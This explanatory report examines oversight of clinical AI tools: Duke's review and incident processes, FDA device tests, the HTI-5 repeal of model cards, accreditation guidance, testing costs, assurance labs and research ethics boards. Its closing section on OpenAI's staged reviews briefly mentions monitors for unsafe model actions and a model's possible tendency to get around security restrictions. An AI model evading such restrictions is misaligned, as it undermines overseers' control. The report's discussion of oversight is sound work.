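| General deployment | The tool goes into wide use, with regular monitoring | Every ward uses the tool, and staff keep checking samples |

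Teams submit evidence at checkpoints along the way. A draft form from May 2024, Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024), covers tools on a fast track. Before clinical use, a team may have to provide:

- results from live data, and a check of the tool on a small, representative group of patients
- an updated analysis of the risks and how to reduce them
- training materials and a fact sheet for users
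- a monitoring plan, with the measures, how often to review them, and criteria for updating or retiring the tool

The form lists these items as "potential supportive evidence", which suggests that reviewers have some discretion. Reviewers may also require an approved IRB protocol. At a later checkpoint, which Michigan's charter doesn't include, the team submits a monitoring report on how the tool has performed, whether people use it and how it has affected care.

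Reviewers judge the evidence against five principles: clinical value and safety, fairness, usability, transparency and regulatory compliance. *Translating ethical and quality principles for the effective, safe and fair development* turns these principles into specific criteria and applies them to four technologies at Duke.

A committee grants approval, and the form doesn't name an official who must sign. The committee's co-chairs in 2022 were the medical school's vice dean for data science and the health system's chief health information officer, according to Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight*. The committee also includes the chairs of its regulatory, evaluation and implementation subcommittees (Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee*).

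The committee was managing 52 models when *A framework for the oversight and local deployment* (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues, 2022) described the program. That was before the release of ChatGPT, and the number has probably changed a great deal since. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) still cites 52 as the count at the time of publication, and Duke Health's current description of the program gives no newer figure. Without one, outsiders can't judge whether the committee has enough staff for its workload.

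### Changes for language models

Duke designed the program for predictive models, which typically produce a score or an alert. The 2024 form adds hallucinations to the false positives and false negatives that a team must consider. Teams should also document changes, but most of the form's examples, such as new inputs or a new alert threshold, are still for predictive models. A language model tool can also behave differently after someone rewrites its instructions or the vendor replaces the underlying model.

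Duke Health's *Publications* summarizes separate methods that Duke researchers have developed for testing language model tools. SCRIBE, a method for testing ambient scribes, combines expert review, automated scoring and simulated difficult cases. Another study found that Epic's drafted replies to patients did well on tone and readability but were sometimes incomplete.

In *AI Safety in Health Systems*, Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) recommend that the team deploying a general chat tool define its range of uses and test its safety across that range. Under this recommendation, VA would have had to either test note-writing in VA GPT or exclude it from the permitted uses. The advice is for hospitals in general, so it doesn't establish what Duke itself requires.

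Duke may have changed its rules since then. Duke Health's *News & Events* lists a March 2026 webinar on updates to ABCDS policy and practice, but it was open only to Duke Health faculty, staff and students.

### From a safety report to a fix

The paper by Joyce and colleagues is also the main public account of Duke's incident process. Economou directs the program that runs it, so this is partly Duke's description of itself. The process works inside the ordinary system for reporting patient safety events:

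1. Each tool has a clinical owner and a model owner, who are accountable for its deployment. Users should learn about the tool's known risks, and how to report problems, before they start.
2. When something goes wrong, a member of staff files an ordinary patient safety report, which includes a flag for AI.
3. If the event has a flag, an AI clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team join the usual safety review. They work with the two owners on a root cause analysis, which looks for the underlying reason the event could happen.
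4. The reviewer records the cause, the severity, the planned fix and the potential for harm, even if nobody was hurt. Severe events go to the leaders of AI governance as needed.
5. The owners put the fix in place.

Problems that aren't safety events, such as a confusing screen or a tool that doesn't suit the way a clinic works, go into a central log. Dashboards show leaders how many issues, safety events and severe events each tool has had, and where. The dashboards separate harm, harm that staff reduced, and near misses. The counts are normalized, presumably so that a widely used tool doesn't look dangerous just because it generates more reports.

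Bringing in the governance team is a sensible precaution. The owners know the tool best, but they may be reluctant to find fault with it. The paper recommends that hospitals separate the team that deploys a tool from the team that oversees it. Stanford doesn't appear to have done this when it measured ChatEHR's errors.

### How the system could miss a drug allergy

Suppose a language model drafts a discharge summary that leaves out the patient's penicillin allergy, and the doctor signs it without noticing. The patient moves to a nursing home, where the staff have only the summary and give her amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. She has a severe reaction, and an ambulance takes her back to Duke, where a nurse files a safety report.

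If the report carries the AI flag, the reviewers can compare the draft, the signed summary and the data the model received. They might find that the allergy list never reached the model, in which case the model owner has to repair the data connection. If the model received the list but left the allergy out of the draft, the owner could have ordinary software copy allergies into every summary. If the draft included the allergy and the doctor deleted it by mistake, changing the model wouldn't help.

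The reviewers could also look for other patients with the same problem, which is probably the most valuable thing the process can do. A broken data connection might have affected hundreds of summaries, and staff could correct them before anyone else got the wrong drug.

But the nurse may not know that AI was involved. She sees an allergic reaction and a doctor's signed summary that may look like any other. If she reports a medication error without the flag, the ordinary review might conclude that the doctor forgot the allergy and should be more careful. The connection would then stay broken, and the AI would keep producing unsafe summaries.

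Duke could also miss the event in other ways. The ambulance might go to a different hospital, whose staff have even less reason to suspect Duke's software. The patient's family might complain, but Joyce and colleagues point out that patients often can't see the AI tools used in their care. A doctor might also notice the missing allergy in an earlier draft and add it without reporting the error. A report of that near miss could have warned Duke before anyone was hurt, but reporting takes longer than the few seconds needed to fix the draft. The paper suggests putting a button beside the draft for marking bad outputs, which would make reporting easier.

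Joyce and colleagues don't specify who sets Duke's flag. Software could set it automatically for any patient whose record includes a recent AI draft. But if AI drafted every discharge summary, nearly every report about a recently discharged patient would get a flag, and the AI reviewers would soon have more reports than they could handle. It might work better to give the ordinary safety reviewers a list of the AI tools used in the patient's care and have them consider each one.

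Duke could catch omitted allergies without waiting for a report. Medical record systems usually store allergies as a list, so software could compare the list with each summary before the doctor signs it. This wouldn't work for some omissions, such as a symptom that appears only in a nurse's note.

### What Duke hasn't published

The design of Duke's incident process is documented, but neither the white paper nor Duke Health's list of publications reports how many events staff have flagged, what caused them, or whether the fixes prevented further harm.

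A count of flagged events would help, but a rise could mean either that the tools had become more dangerous or that staff had become better at recognizing AI's role. Duke could learn more by checking unflagged reports. Suppose its AI reviewers examined a random 500 of these and found that AI had contributed to ten, or 2%. If staff filed 10,000 unflagged reports a year, the flag would be missing about 200 AI-related events, with a 95% range of roughly 100 to 370. Repeating this check each year would show whether training or a better form had helped, though it would still miss events that nobody reported.

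Outside researchers have also questioned the monitoring. *AEGIS*, which proposes a rival framework, describes ABCDS monitoring as periodic human review and lists its method for detecting drift as "not specified". Drift is a change in a tool's performance over time, which can happen when the hospital starts treating different patients. The AEGIS framework checks for drift continuously, using a statistical test and a fixed threshold. Its developers have an interest in showing what other frameworks lack, and they may not have considered everything Duke's dashboards do. A statistical test is also easier to apply to lab values than to the text of a discharge summary.

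### Oversight after launch at other hospitals

Many hospitals seem to do much less than Duke after launch. Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) covers a July meeting of about 50 health system executives, faculty members and sponsors in Los Angeles. They thought hospitals reviewed new tools well but had poor answers to the question of who checks a tool 18 months later. Scribes were a partial exception, with "decent" ongoing quality checks.

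One leader described the continuing costs of radiology tools that move urgent scans to the top of the list. Doctors needed training to respond to the notifications, and the hospital needed new compliance arrangements, but the business case had included neither. A meeting of 50 people is weak evidence about US hospitals, although these executives had little reason to make their own oversight look worse than it is.

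Joyce and colleagues report that five groups at Bryan Health, covering areas such as clinical care and security, each have a 12-question assessment for proposed AI tools. The health system was still working out its criteria for overseeing tools after deployment.

Published guidance has a similar imbalance, though its size depends on what reviewers count. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* cites a 2024 review by Khan and colleagues of 25 frameworks for introducing clinical AI. Of these, 84% covered planning, 60% evaluation, and only 24% improvement after deployment. However, Hussein and colleagues reviewed 29 articles and found that monitoring and maintenance were among the topics that received the most attention. Both findings can be right, because an article can recommend monitoring without explaining what a hospital should do with the results. Hussein and colleagues also note that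 only about two-thirds of US hospitals that use predictive models assess them for accuracy, and half for bias.

### Updates, re-review and shutdown

Even a hospital that monitors its tools may not know when they change. Jennifer McCaney, chief innovation officer at UCLA Health, told the Los Angeles meeting that nearly every product a health system buys will soon contain AI that updates on the vendor's schedule. AI features can also appear in payroll or purchasing software the hospital already owns, so its AI governance committee may never review them. McCaney expects hospitals to choose vendors partly by how well the vendors monitor their own products. That may be unavoidable, but it would leave vendors responsible for noticing their own mistakes.

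A contract can at least require the vendor to announce changes. Joyce and colleagues recommend that vendors highlight any new version that may affect safety, and that hospitals consider whether it needs another review. *From model failure to system harm* calls for "proportionate revalidation" after a material change to the model, data or software version. A tool would need a new test if its underlying model were replaced, but not if only a button changed color.

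For a summarizer, the hospital could keep a fixed set of old records and run each new version on them, as Stanford does with its automations. A small set will reveal only large changes. Suppose the old version omitted an allergy in 1% of summaries. On 200 records, it would make two such omissions on average. If the new version made four, its error rate might have doubled, but a version with an unchanged error rate would make four or more about one time in seven. The hospital would need a larger test, or the automated comparison with the allergy list, to tell whether the error rate had changed.

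Joyce and colleagues also advise hospitals to decide before launch what would make them pause a tool and how staff would work without it. Planning for work without the tool can be harder. In December 2026, Hughes reported in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* that the institute was extending an AI voice agent to all eight of its locations. In a pilot, the agent had reduced the share of calls that went directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds.

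If Duke had to switch the agent off, the number of calls going straight to nurses would almost triple, assuming patients called as often as before. A shutdown plan would work only if the institute still had enough nurses to answer those calls or could quickly find more. The drop in calls going straight to nurses doesn't show whether the agent recognizes urgent problems, such as a fever during chemotherapy. The institute would need to check that separately, for example by having nurses listen to a sample of the calls they no longer receive directly.

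If a tool's clinical owner leaves the hospital and no one takes over, a warning may go to an email account that nobody reads. Joyce and colleagues include reassigning owners among the tasks that follow deployment.

### What a shared registry could reveal

Some problems are too rare for one hospital to recognize. Suppose, again for illustration, that a summarizer leaves out a dangerous allergy once in every 5,000 summaries. A hospital that produces 10,000 summaries a year would have two such errors. If staff reported and flagged one in ten, the hospital would get an average of 0.2 reports a year, or one every five years. The chance of receiving at least two in the same year, which might suggest a pattern, would be

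$$1 - e^{-0.2}(1 + 0.2) \approx 0.018$$

or less than 2%. But if 100 similar hospitals used the tool and sent their reports to one registry, it would receive about 20 a year. Its staff could then see that they all involved the same product, or that they began after the same update.

The American College of Radiology already runs a registry that automatically collects performance data on certain AI tools from participating organizations. The College sends each organization its own results and looks for trends across all of them. This approach suits radiology because software can compare an AI tool's finding with the radiologist's report, but discharge summaries have no such ready comparison.

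Broader registries are at an earlier stage. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags* describes the Coalition for Health AI's plan for a national registry, where health systems would use common measures to report how a model performs locally. Michael Pencina and two Duke colleagues have proposed that hospitals keep local registries, similar to the systems that IRBs use to track studies, and feed them into a national one.

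Shared measures matter because hospitals may count different things as errors. They may also use different settings or instructions with the same product, so a registry would have to record these along with the version number. Otherwise, people using the registry might blame a vendor for a mistake in one hospital's setup.

Hospitals may also hesitate to share evidence that patients could use in a lawsuit. Joyce and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider legal protections for hospitals that share safety information. Such protections would probably lead to more reports, but if they also kept the reports from injured patients, those patients could find it harder to learn what went wrong.

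A registry that relied on staff reports would have the same weakness as Duke's flag. If nurses at all 100 hospitals recorded the allergic reactions as ordinary medication errors, the registry would receive no reports of them. Automatic data collection avoids this problem for errors that software can recognize, such as an allergy missing from a summary, so those errors are a practical starting point for a registry of language model tools.

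## Outside standards, and hospitals without the staff to meet them

A hospital can learn from a registry what went wrong elsewhere, but for most language model tools, such as chart summarizers, nobody outside the hospital decides whether the tool is good enough to use. IHI's *AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement that draws on discussions among ten health care organizations, calls this a "flipped responsibility" because the hospital, rather than the vendor or a regulator, has to validate the tool.

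Joyce and colleagues call federal oversight fragmented. The FDA regulates software that counts as a medical device, HHS's Office for Civil Rights enforces rules on privacy and discrimination, and the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification program for health record software. Many documentation tools fall outside the FDA's authority, and some outside federal regulation altogether. Hospitals have to fill this gap themselves, whether they have a standing program, as Duke does, or are rural hospitals with two IT staff.

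### Which tools the FDA treats as devices

Under the 21st Century Cures Act, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it passes four tests. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on January 29 to replace a version about three weeks old, explains how the FDA interprets them:

- The software does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
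- It works from medical information, such as a lab result or a radiologist's written report.
- It supports a health care professional's decision without directing it. Software that makes recommendations to patients fails this test.
- It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she need not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA thinks a clinician facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time for that review, so software for critical, time-sensitive tasks fails the fourth test. A tool that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble can go unregulated, while one that predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours counts as a device.

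The table applies these tests to the kinds of tools that hospitals have tried. The statuses are interpretations, not FDA rulings on particular products.

| Tool | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chart summarizer for doctors | Not a device | The FDA lists patient summaries, such as discharge papers, among functions that pass the third test |
| Ambient scribe that only writes up the visit | Not a device | It documents care and recommends nothing |
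| Reply drafted for a clinician to edit | Unclear | A clinician reads it first, but the advice is for the patient |
| General chat tool sold for office work | Not a device | The seller doesn't intend it for diagnosis or treatment |
| Chatbot that suggests diagnoses to patients | Device | Its recommendations go to patients |
| Sepsis alert | Device | Staff must act quickly |

Software can count as a device without the FDA having reviewed it. Under its policies, the agency doesn't enforce its device requirements for some low-risk software, including some for patients. The new guidance extends this approach to software that gives a doctor a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. In one of the FDA's examples, software turns a radiologist's findings into a draft summary with a specific diagnosis, which a professional then revises and finalizes. The FDA would still oversee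 the same software if it read the scan itself. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, treats this example as a new signal the industry had been waiting for about documentation tools.

The fourth test depends on what the developer intends. Software can pass because it lets clinicians review its reasoning, whether or not they do. The clinician check therefore helps keep tools out of federal review even though it often fails, as the simulation by Biro and colleagues showed.

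Still, it isn't obvious that the FDA should review every summarizer. A vendor may replace the underlying model several times a year, and a federal reviewer could not test each version on each hospital's records. The more practical problem with forgoing FDA review is that hospitals lose information about the software. For software that relies on the fourth test, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and validated it, and identify any patient groups for whom its performance is untested or highly variable. A hospital could ask for that explanation before buying, but the guidance is nonbinding and lets developers use other approaches.

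### The disclosure rule that ends on December 28

Until recently, a different federal rule gave hospitals some of this information. Since January 2025, federally certified record software has had to show users 31 facts about any predictive tool it supplies, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). They include who paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. People in the industry call this a "model card" and compare it to a nutrition label. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks, which included watching for drift (Pennic, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, 2026).

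In October 2026, ONC finalized a rule called HTI-5 that removes both duties. It takes effect on December 28, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, so the old requirements are still formally in force in early December. ONC had first planned to drop 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria, according to its page on the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. In the end it dropped 14 and revised another seven (Vaidya (2026), *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). It still removed the model card requirement, even though a large majority of the public comments on it opposed the change.

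ONC gave three reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms falls under the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The first is probably true, but several commenters replied that the cards' main readers were the hospital's purchasing, safety and governance staff. An AI committee needs to know what data a sepsis model was trained on, even if nurses never look it up.

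The cost argument is harder to assess. HHS puts the savings at $1.55 billion, which sounds like a one-time sum but is the present value of about $108 million a year forever, discounted at 7%:

$$\frac{\$108.1\ \text{million}}{0.07} \approx \$1.54\ \text{billion}$$

Both figures cover the whole rule, so they don't show what the model cards cost. ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), predicts that cheaper certification will bring in more competitors and give hospitals more choice. That would help hospitals, particularly those that can't afford the largest vendors.

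Many tools inside the electronic health record are not medical devices, so the FDA does not review them. Nonalgorithmic argues that the nondiscrimination rule is the only federal minimum standard for these tools, and a tool that is equally inaccurate for everyone could still meet it.

Hospitals can still write the 31 items into their contracts and ask for them again after each update. A large hospital system may well get them, but a small hospital has less bargaining power, so it will lose more from the change. The loss is smaller for language models than for predictive ones, since a model card works best when a tool has one job and a meaningful accuracy figure. A card for a chart summarizer could name the underlying model and describe its testing, but a hospital could not learn from it how often the summaries will omit an allergy listed in the hospital's own records.

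### Seven elements, none of them compulsory

The most prominent private standard is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, which the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of US hospitals, published with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) in September 2025. It has seven elements. The right-hand column gives examples of what a hospital could keep on file for a summarizer, though the guidance does not require them.

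| Element | Possible evidence for a summarizer |
|---|---|
| AI policies and governance structures | The name of the person who approved it, and the conditions |
| Patient privacy and transparency | The notice that tells patients about AI in their care |
| Data security and data use protections | A contract that limits what the vendor may do with records |
| Ongoing quality monitoring | Results from a monthly sample of summaries checked against charts |
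| Voluntary, blinded reporting of AI safety events | Reports sent to an outside body without identifying details |
| Risk and bias assessment | Error rates for different groups of patients |
| Education and training | A record of who has learned the tool's known faults |

The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital can keep its accreditation without showing any of this evidence. Hospitals that adopt all seven elements may also do so in very different depth. "Ongoing quality monitoring" could mean Stanford's automated count of unsupported claims or a quarterly meeting at which nobody reports a problem. To be useful, the standard would have to state how many outputs a hospital should check and what result should make it stop using the tool.

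The two organizations planned to follow the guidance with playbooks and a voluntary certification. CHAI released a governance playbook in May 2026. *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), CHAI's July presentation to a network of New York health centers, mentions the playbook and links to a voluntary Joint Commission certification. That certification covers the responsible use of health data, not AI tools, so a hospital could hold it and still use an inaccurate summarizer. The presentation lists no AI certification among its resources, which suggests that none was open to hospitals by then.

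Hospitals use Joint Commission accreditation to qualify for Medicare, so they have a strong reason to prepare for the possibility that its voluntary guidance might become a condition of accreditation. If it does, the wording of the seven elements will matter much more than it does now.

### How many hospitals test their tools

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, a 2025 study in Health Affairs by Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, is the source of the best-known figures on local validation. The data come from a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those had models from their health record vendor. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had used their own data to evaluate them for accuracy, and 44% had used it to evaluate them for bias. Hospitals were more likely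 to do these evaluations if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger systems or built their own models.

A later ONC brief, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, covers the 2024 survey. By then 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. Of those, 82% reported evaluating it for accuracy and 74% for bias. Some of the increase in evaluation may be real, but the two analyses may have counted evaluations differently. Adoption was also uneven. In multihospital systems, 86% of hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals.

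Hospitals reported both sets of figures themselves, and the figures don't measure how good the tests were. Michigan's study of Epic's sepsis model and an afternoon spent looking through 20 alerts could both count as evaluations. CHAI's slides give bleaker figures, with 72% of health systems using or piloting AI and fewer than 30% having a formal governance framework, but they cite no source for either number.

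The surveys also provide little evidence about language models because they covered predictive AI, which takes less work to test than a summarizer. A hospital that reported testing its sepsis model may never have tested its AI-generated summaries. The testing rate for language models is probably lower, particularly where they appear as a new button in software the hospital already owns.

### Why testing costs a small hospital more

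The number of charts a hospital must read hardly depends on its size. Suppose about 10% of a summarizer's drafts contain an important error, and the hospital wants to estimate that rate to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. It needs roughly

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.10 \times 0.90}{0.05^2} \approx 138$$

summaries. If two clinicians each spend 20 minutes on every summary, the test takes 92 hours. A hospital with 2,000 discharges a month could draw the sample from a couple of days' work and spread the reading across dozens of doctors. One with 60 discharges a month would need more than two months of them, and the 92 hours might fall to three or four people who also see patients.

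Small hospitals therefore have to be more selective about what they review and how. Bryan Health, a health system based in Lincoln, Nebraska, uses five 12-question assessments, for a total of at most 60 questions, and each group answers only the questions it knows something about. This requires no data scientists, and it makes a tool less likely to be approved just because the only person who understood its security problem missed the meeting.

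A questionnaire can't measure accuracy, though. Many of the answers will come from the vendor, whose figures may not match the tool's performance at the hospital, as happened with Epic's first sepsis model. To prepare for problems after launch, a small hospital could easily add one question to each group's 12 questions, asking what would make the hospital switch the tool off.

### What the 2026 playbook offers

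CHAI presented its playbook to the New York health centers as something they could scale down, although it is a general guide for organizations of any size. It has eight parts, from AI policy to staff training. Its modest first steps are to list the AI tools already in use, name someone to own the policy, set up an intake process, and create a way to report incidents. It also suggests exploring shared services with similar organizations and includes sample contract language from two large health systems, Mercy and Kaiser Permanente. The samples could be particularly valuable to a clinic without a lawyer who knows AI.

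The inventory is probably the best place to begin. A health center can't decide which tools to test until it knows which ones it has, and these may include billing software that now drafts appeals or a phone system that answers questions about symptoms. Making the list takes some calls to vendors and a few awkward conversations with staff about which chatbots they use.

The playbook also includes a tool for risk tiering. Reviewers rate 11 features of a product as low, medium or high risk to life and safety, and consider a separate list of risks from data and technology. CHAI works through the example of a scheduling chatbot, but the method is more revealing for a chart summarizer:

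- **Distance from the patient:** high, because a professional uses the summary in making clinical judgments.
- **Human in the loop:** low, if an expert always reviews the output before anyone acts on it.
- **Data transparency:** high, if the hospital can't see what data the underlying model learned from.

The second rating is too generous because it gives full credit for a review regardless of how many errors the reviewer catches. A hospital could start at "medium" and lower the rating only if its clinicians find errors planted in drafts. The third rating wouldn't help a hospital decide which tools to test first. Companies that make leading language models rarely disclose their training data in detail, so nearly every tool built on one would get the same "high". It would be more useful to rate tools on how hard their errors are to notice and how long staff have to correct them, and the playbook's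 list includes versions of both.

CHAI also offers a template for model cards and a public registry where vendors can post them. These could replace part of what HTI-5 removes, but only for vendors that choose to take part, and those with poor results have the least reason to.

### Sharing the testing

If ten small hospitals used the same summarizer and pooled their testing, each would review about 14 summaries instead of 138, or nine hours of clinicians' time. They could also hire an outside laboratory. Proposals for "assurance labs", which would test medical AI for many hospitals, have circulated since 2023, and CHAI drew up plans to certify such labs.

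A lab has advantages even over a rich hospital. It can run several vendors' products on the same records, which few hospitals could afford, and it has no executives who expect the product to save them money. When a vendor changes its model, one lab can repeat the test for every hospital that uses it.

But IHI warns that labs can fall short when their test setting doesn't reflect the variety of real patients and places of care. Epic's updated sepsis model, for example, needed very different alarm thresholds at different hospitals. A summarizer may have a cruder local problem, such as a broken connection to one hospital's allergy list. A lab would not see that fault, and it could also be missed in an average across ten hospitals.

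The other objection is about who runs the labs and writes the standards. CHAI's members include Microsoft and Google as well as large health systems, and people from Duke and Stanford helped found it. In 2024, several Republican members of Congress objected that labs tied to such a group might judge the products of its members' competitors. HHS officials similarly argued in 2025 that the coalition could shut out start-ups, and stressed that it did not speak for the government.

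These critics have a point, but how much it matters depends on what the coalition is doing. A badly chosen question on a free worksheet does little damage, since any hospital can cross it out. A test that every hospital required a product to pass before buying it would have far more influence. Large companies could shape the test around what their own products do well, and a start-up might not be able to afford it. Large academic hospitals might also unintentionally write standards that assume a staff like their own. But excluding all vendors and hospitals with AI experience would probably make the tests worse, because few of the people left would know where the software fails.

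A recent federal example suggests that independent review isn't enough unless the findings are published. Medicare is running a pilot in six states in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in the first three months the agency sent compliance demands to four of its six AI vendors, over problems such as late decisions and apparently wrong denials. The public learned this only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. So clinicians approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38), which any hospital choosing among those vendors would have wanted to know.

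An assurance lab could avoid the same secrecy by naming its funders, explaining how it scored the answers, and publishing its results for every product, including failures. It could also charge the same fee whatever the result. Hospitals would then have some reason to trust it even if its board included people from the industry.

Each hospital would still need a small test of its own, mainly to catch faults in its setup. Twenty records would be enough for this. If a bad connection spoiled 15% of the summaries, the chance that at least one of the 20 would show the problem is

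$$1 - 0.85^{20} \approx 0.96$$

Two clinicians could read them in less than seven hours each. Such a test would miss a dangerous error that occurs once in 500 summaries, so the hospital would have to rely on the lab, or on other hospitals' reports, to find it.

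## Applying hospital-style review to AI in other settings

Language models also write letters, sort applications and answer questions in offices that have nothing like a hospital's AI governance committee. One way to apply the hospital model there would be to require a similar committee at any institution that uses AI in decisions or services that seriously affect people. The committee would have the power to refuse a tool, test it on the institution's own cases, limit what staff may use it for, and end its use.

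A body with only some of these powers leaves gaps. Michigan Medicine's charter has no step for reviewing a tool again after launch, and nobody at VHA had tested its chat tools on clinical notes.

Hospital-style review in other settings would be deployment-level oversight, meaning review of an AI system for a particular use in the place where it will operate. It is separate from a developer's or government's review of the underlying model. A developer can test whether its model helps people write malware, and the result will matter to every customer. But the developer can't find out whether the model misreads one city's code for "income not verified", because it doesn't have the city's files. A local body has those files but no way to run a serious malware test.

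### Earlier review boards for companies and universities

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, proposed something similar for companies in *Consumer Subject Review Boards* (2013). He worried about businesses that study their customers closely enough to exploit them, for example by working out when a dieter is least able to resist junk food. A university researcher who ran experiments on people would have to justify them to an IRB, but a company using the same methods for profit would not.

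Calo suggested that each company doing large-scale consumer research set up a small committee of employees with different training, such as law and engineering. He didn't want to put companies under the full IRB rules, because they have to move quickly and protect trade secrets. The committee would fast-track projects clearly meant to help customers and look more closely at projects such as a study of how long moviegoers will sit through commercials before they demand a refund. Companies that followed the process might avoid scandals and perhaps earn a "safe harbor" from the Federal Trade Commission, meaning some protection from enforcement.

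The idea got more attention after Facebook's "emotional contagion" study, in which the company altered what some users saw to test whether moods spread online. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Beyond the Common Rule* describes a follow-up paper that developed Calo's proposal. According to Stanford CIS's *Not all creepy*, Calo thought a board would have helped Facebook by giving it set criteria and a record of when and why it approved the study. A record is useful even when the decision is bad, because outsiders can see what the reviewers considered. But Calo also expected companies to find ways to game the system, and a committee made up only of employees would make that easier.

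Stanford has tried a broadly similar board for AI research. Its Ethics and Society Review (ESR) considers harm to society, which the Common Rule's clause on long-range effects excludes from IRB review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe the process in *ESR*. Researchers who want a grant from the university's AI institute attach a short statement of the project's main risks to society and how they will reduce them. The institute chooses the proposals it wants to fund and sends them to a panel of faculty from fields such as philosophy, medicine and computer science. The panel can raise new risks, ask for changes or suggest collaborators. The institute releases no money until the process is complete, but it makes the final decision itself.

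The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It went back to the researchers at least once on every large proposal and 29% of the small ones. In a survey, 58% of researchers felt the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. Bernstein said in Stanford Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A* that he had expected complaints about red tape.

The survey was small. CASBS, the Stanford research center that administers the ESR, gives 95% confidence intervals of 37% to 77% for the first figure and 87% to 100% for the second. These intervals are consistent with about 26 responses, 15 of them from researchers who felt some influence. Researchers may also be reluctant to criticize a process their next grant depends on, although people from outside the ESR and the funding program conducted the interviews. A changed design isn't necessarily safer, and, as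 with IRBs, nobody has measured how much harm the reviews prevented.

By November 2024, the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals, which together accounted for over $67 million in research funds. Stanford HAI (2024) lists the risks that came up most often:

| Risk | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| Bias | 80% |
| Deliberate misuse | 61% |
| Worsening inequality | 60% |
| Loss of privacy | 45% |
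| Errors in the tool or model | 34% |
| Excluding the people affected | 26% |
| Users misapplying or misreading the tool | 23% |

The panel's questions can be more useful than these categories suggest. One team wanted to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and realized that someone could use the tool to find poisons. The team planned to publicize the intended uses and monitor other uses, but the panel pushed for stronger safeguards. The researchers consulted policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and returned to the ESR, which began developing its own framework for misuse of AI in biomedicine.

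Stanford HAI also gives the example of a team that promises its clinical tool will be "augmenting, not replacing" doctors. Panelists might ask how the design would put that principle into practice, since the principle alone may not prevent automation bias. Any body that reviews AI used at work should ask the same question whenever someone offers human review as a safeguard.

The ESR reviews plans, so it has no finished tool to test on anyone's records. It also loses most of its leverage once the institute has released the money. AI conferences, by contrast, review research after it is done. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that NeurIPS, one of the largest, set ethics guidelines in 2021, accepted several papers on conditions and rejected one on ethical grounds.

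Interest in alternatives to the IRB has continued in medicine. Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady, in *Institutional Review Board Approval*, cite the argument that IRBs may be the wrong bodies to oversee clinical trials that involve AI, because they assess risks and benefits to individuals. The paper suggests that investigators assess risks to society in advance, much as the ESR requires. This would improve the research, but it wouldn't help an institution that buys a finished product.

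### What developers and governments can review

OpenAI's internal safety reviews are a little like a hospital's. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). During research, the model trains in isolated computing environments without live internet access. Before employees use it outside those environments, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before public release, the model undergoes more safety tests, and staff examine the alerts from internal use. Outside parties also test the most capable models.

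Duke's program follows a similar sequence, testing a tool on past data, then running it silently, then giving it to a small group of users. The checks between stages can also hold a model back. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI delayed models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

OpenAI decides on safeguards internally. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. OpenAI also does not claim to have solved the problem of evidence. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes the safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, as an "aspirational north star".

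During the second stage, OpenAI is both vendor and deployer. Its employees use the model with the company's own code and internal messages, so OpenAI can learn a lot about how the model behaves there. This is local testing, but only for OpenAI's own setting. The results may reveal a general tendency to get around security restrictions, but they won't show whether a housing agency's letters give the right appeal deadline.

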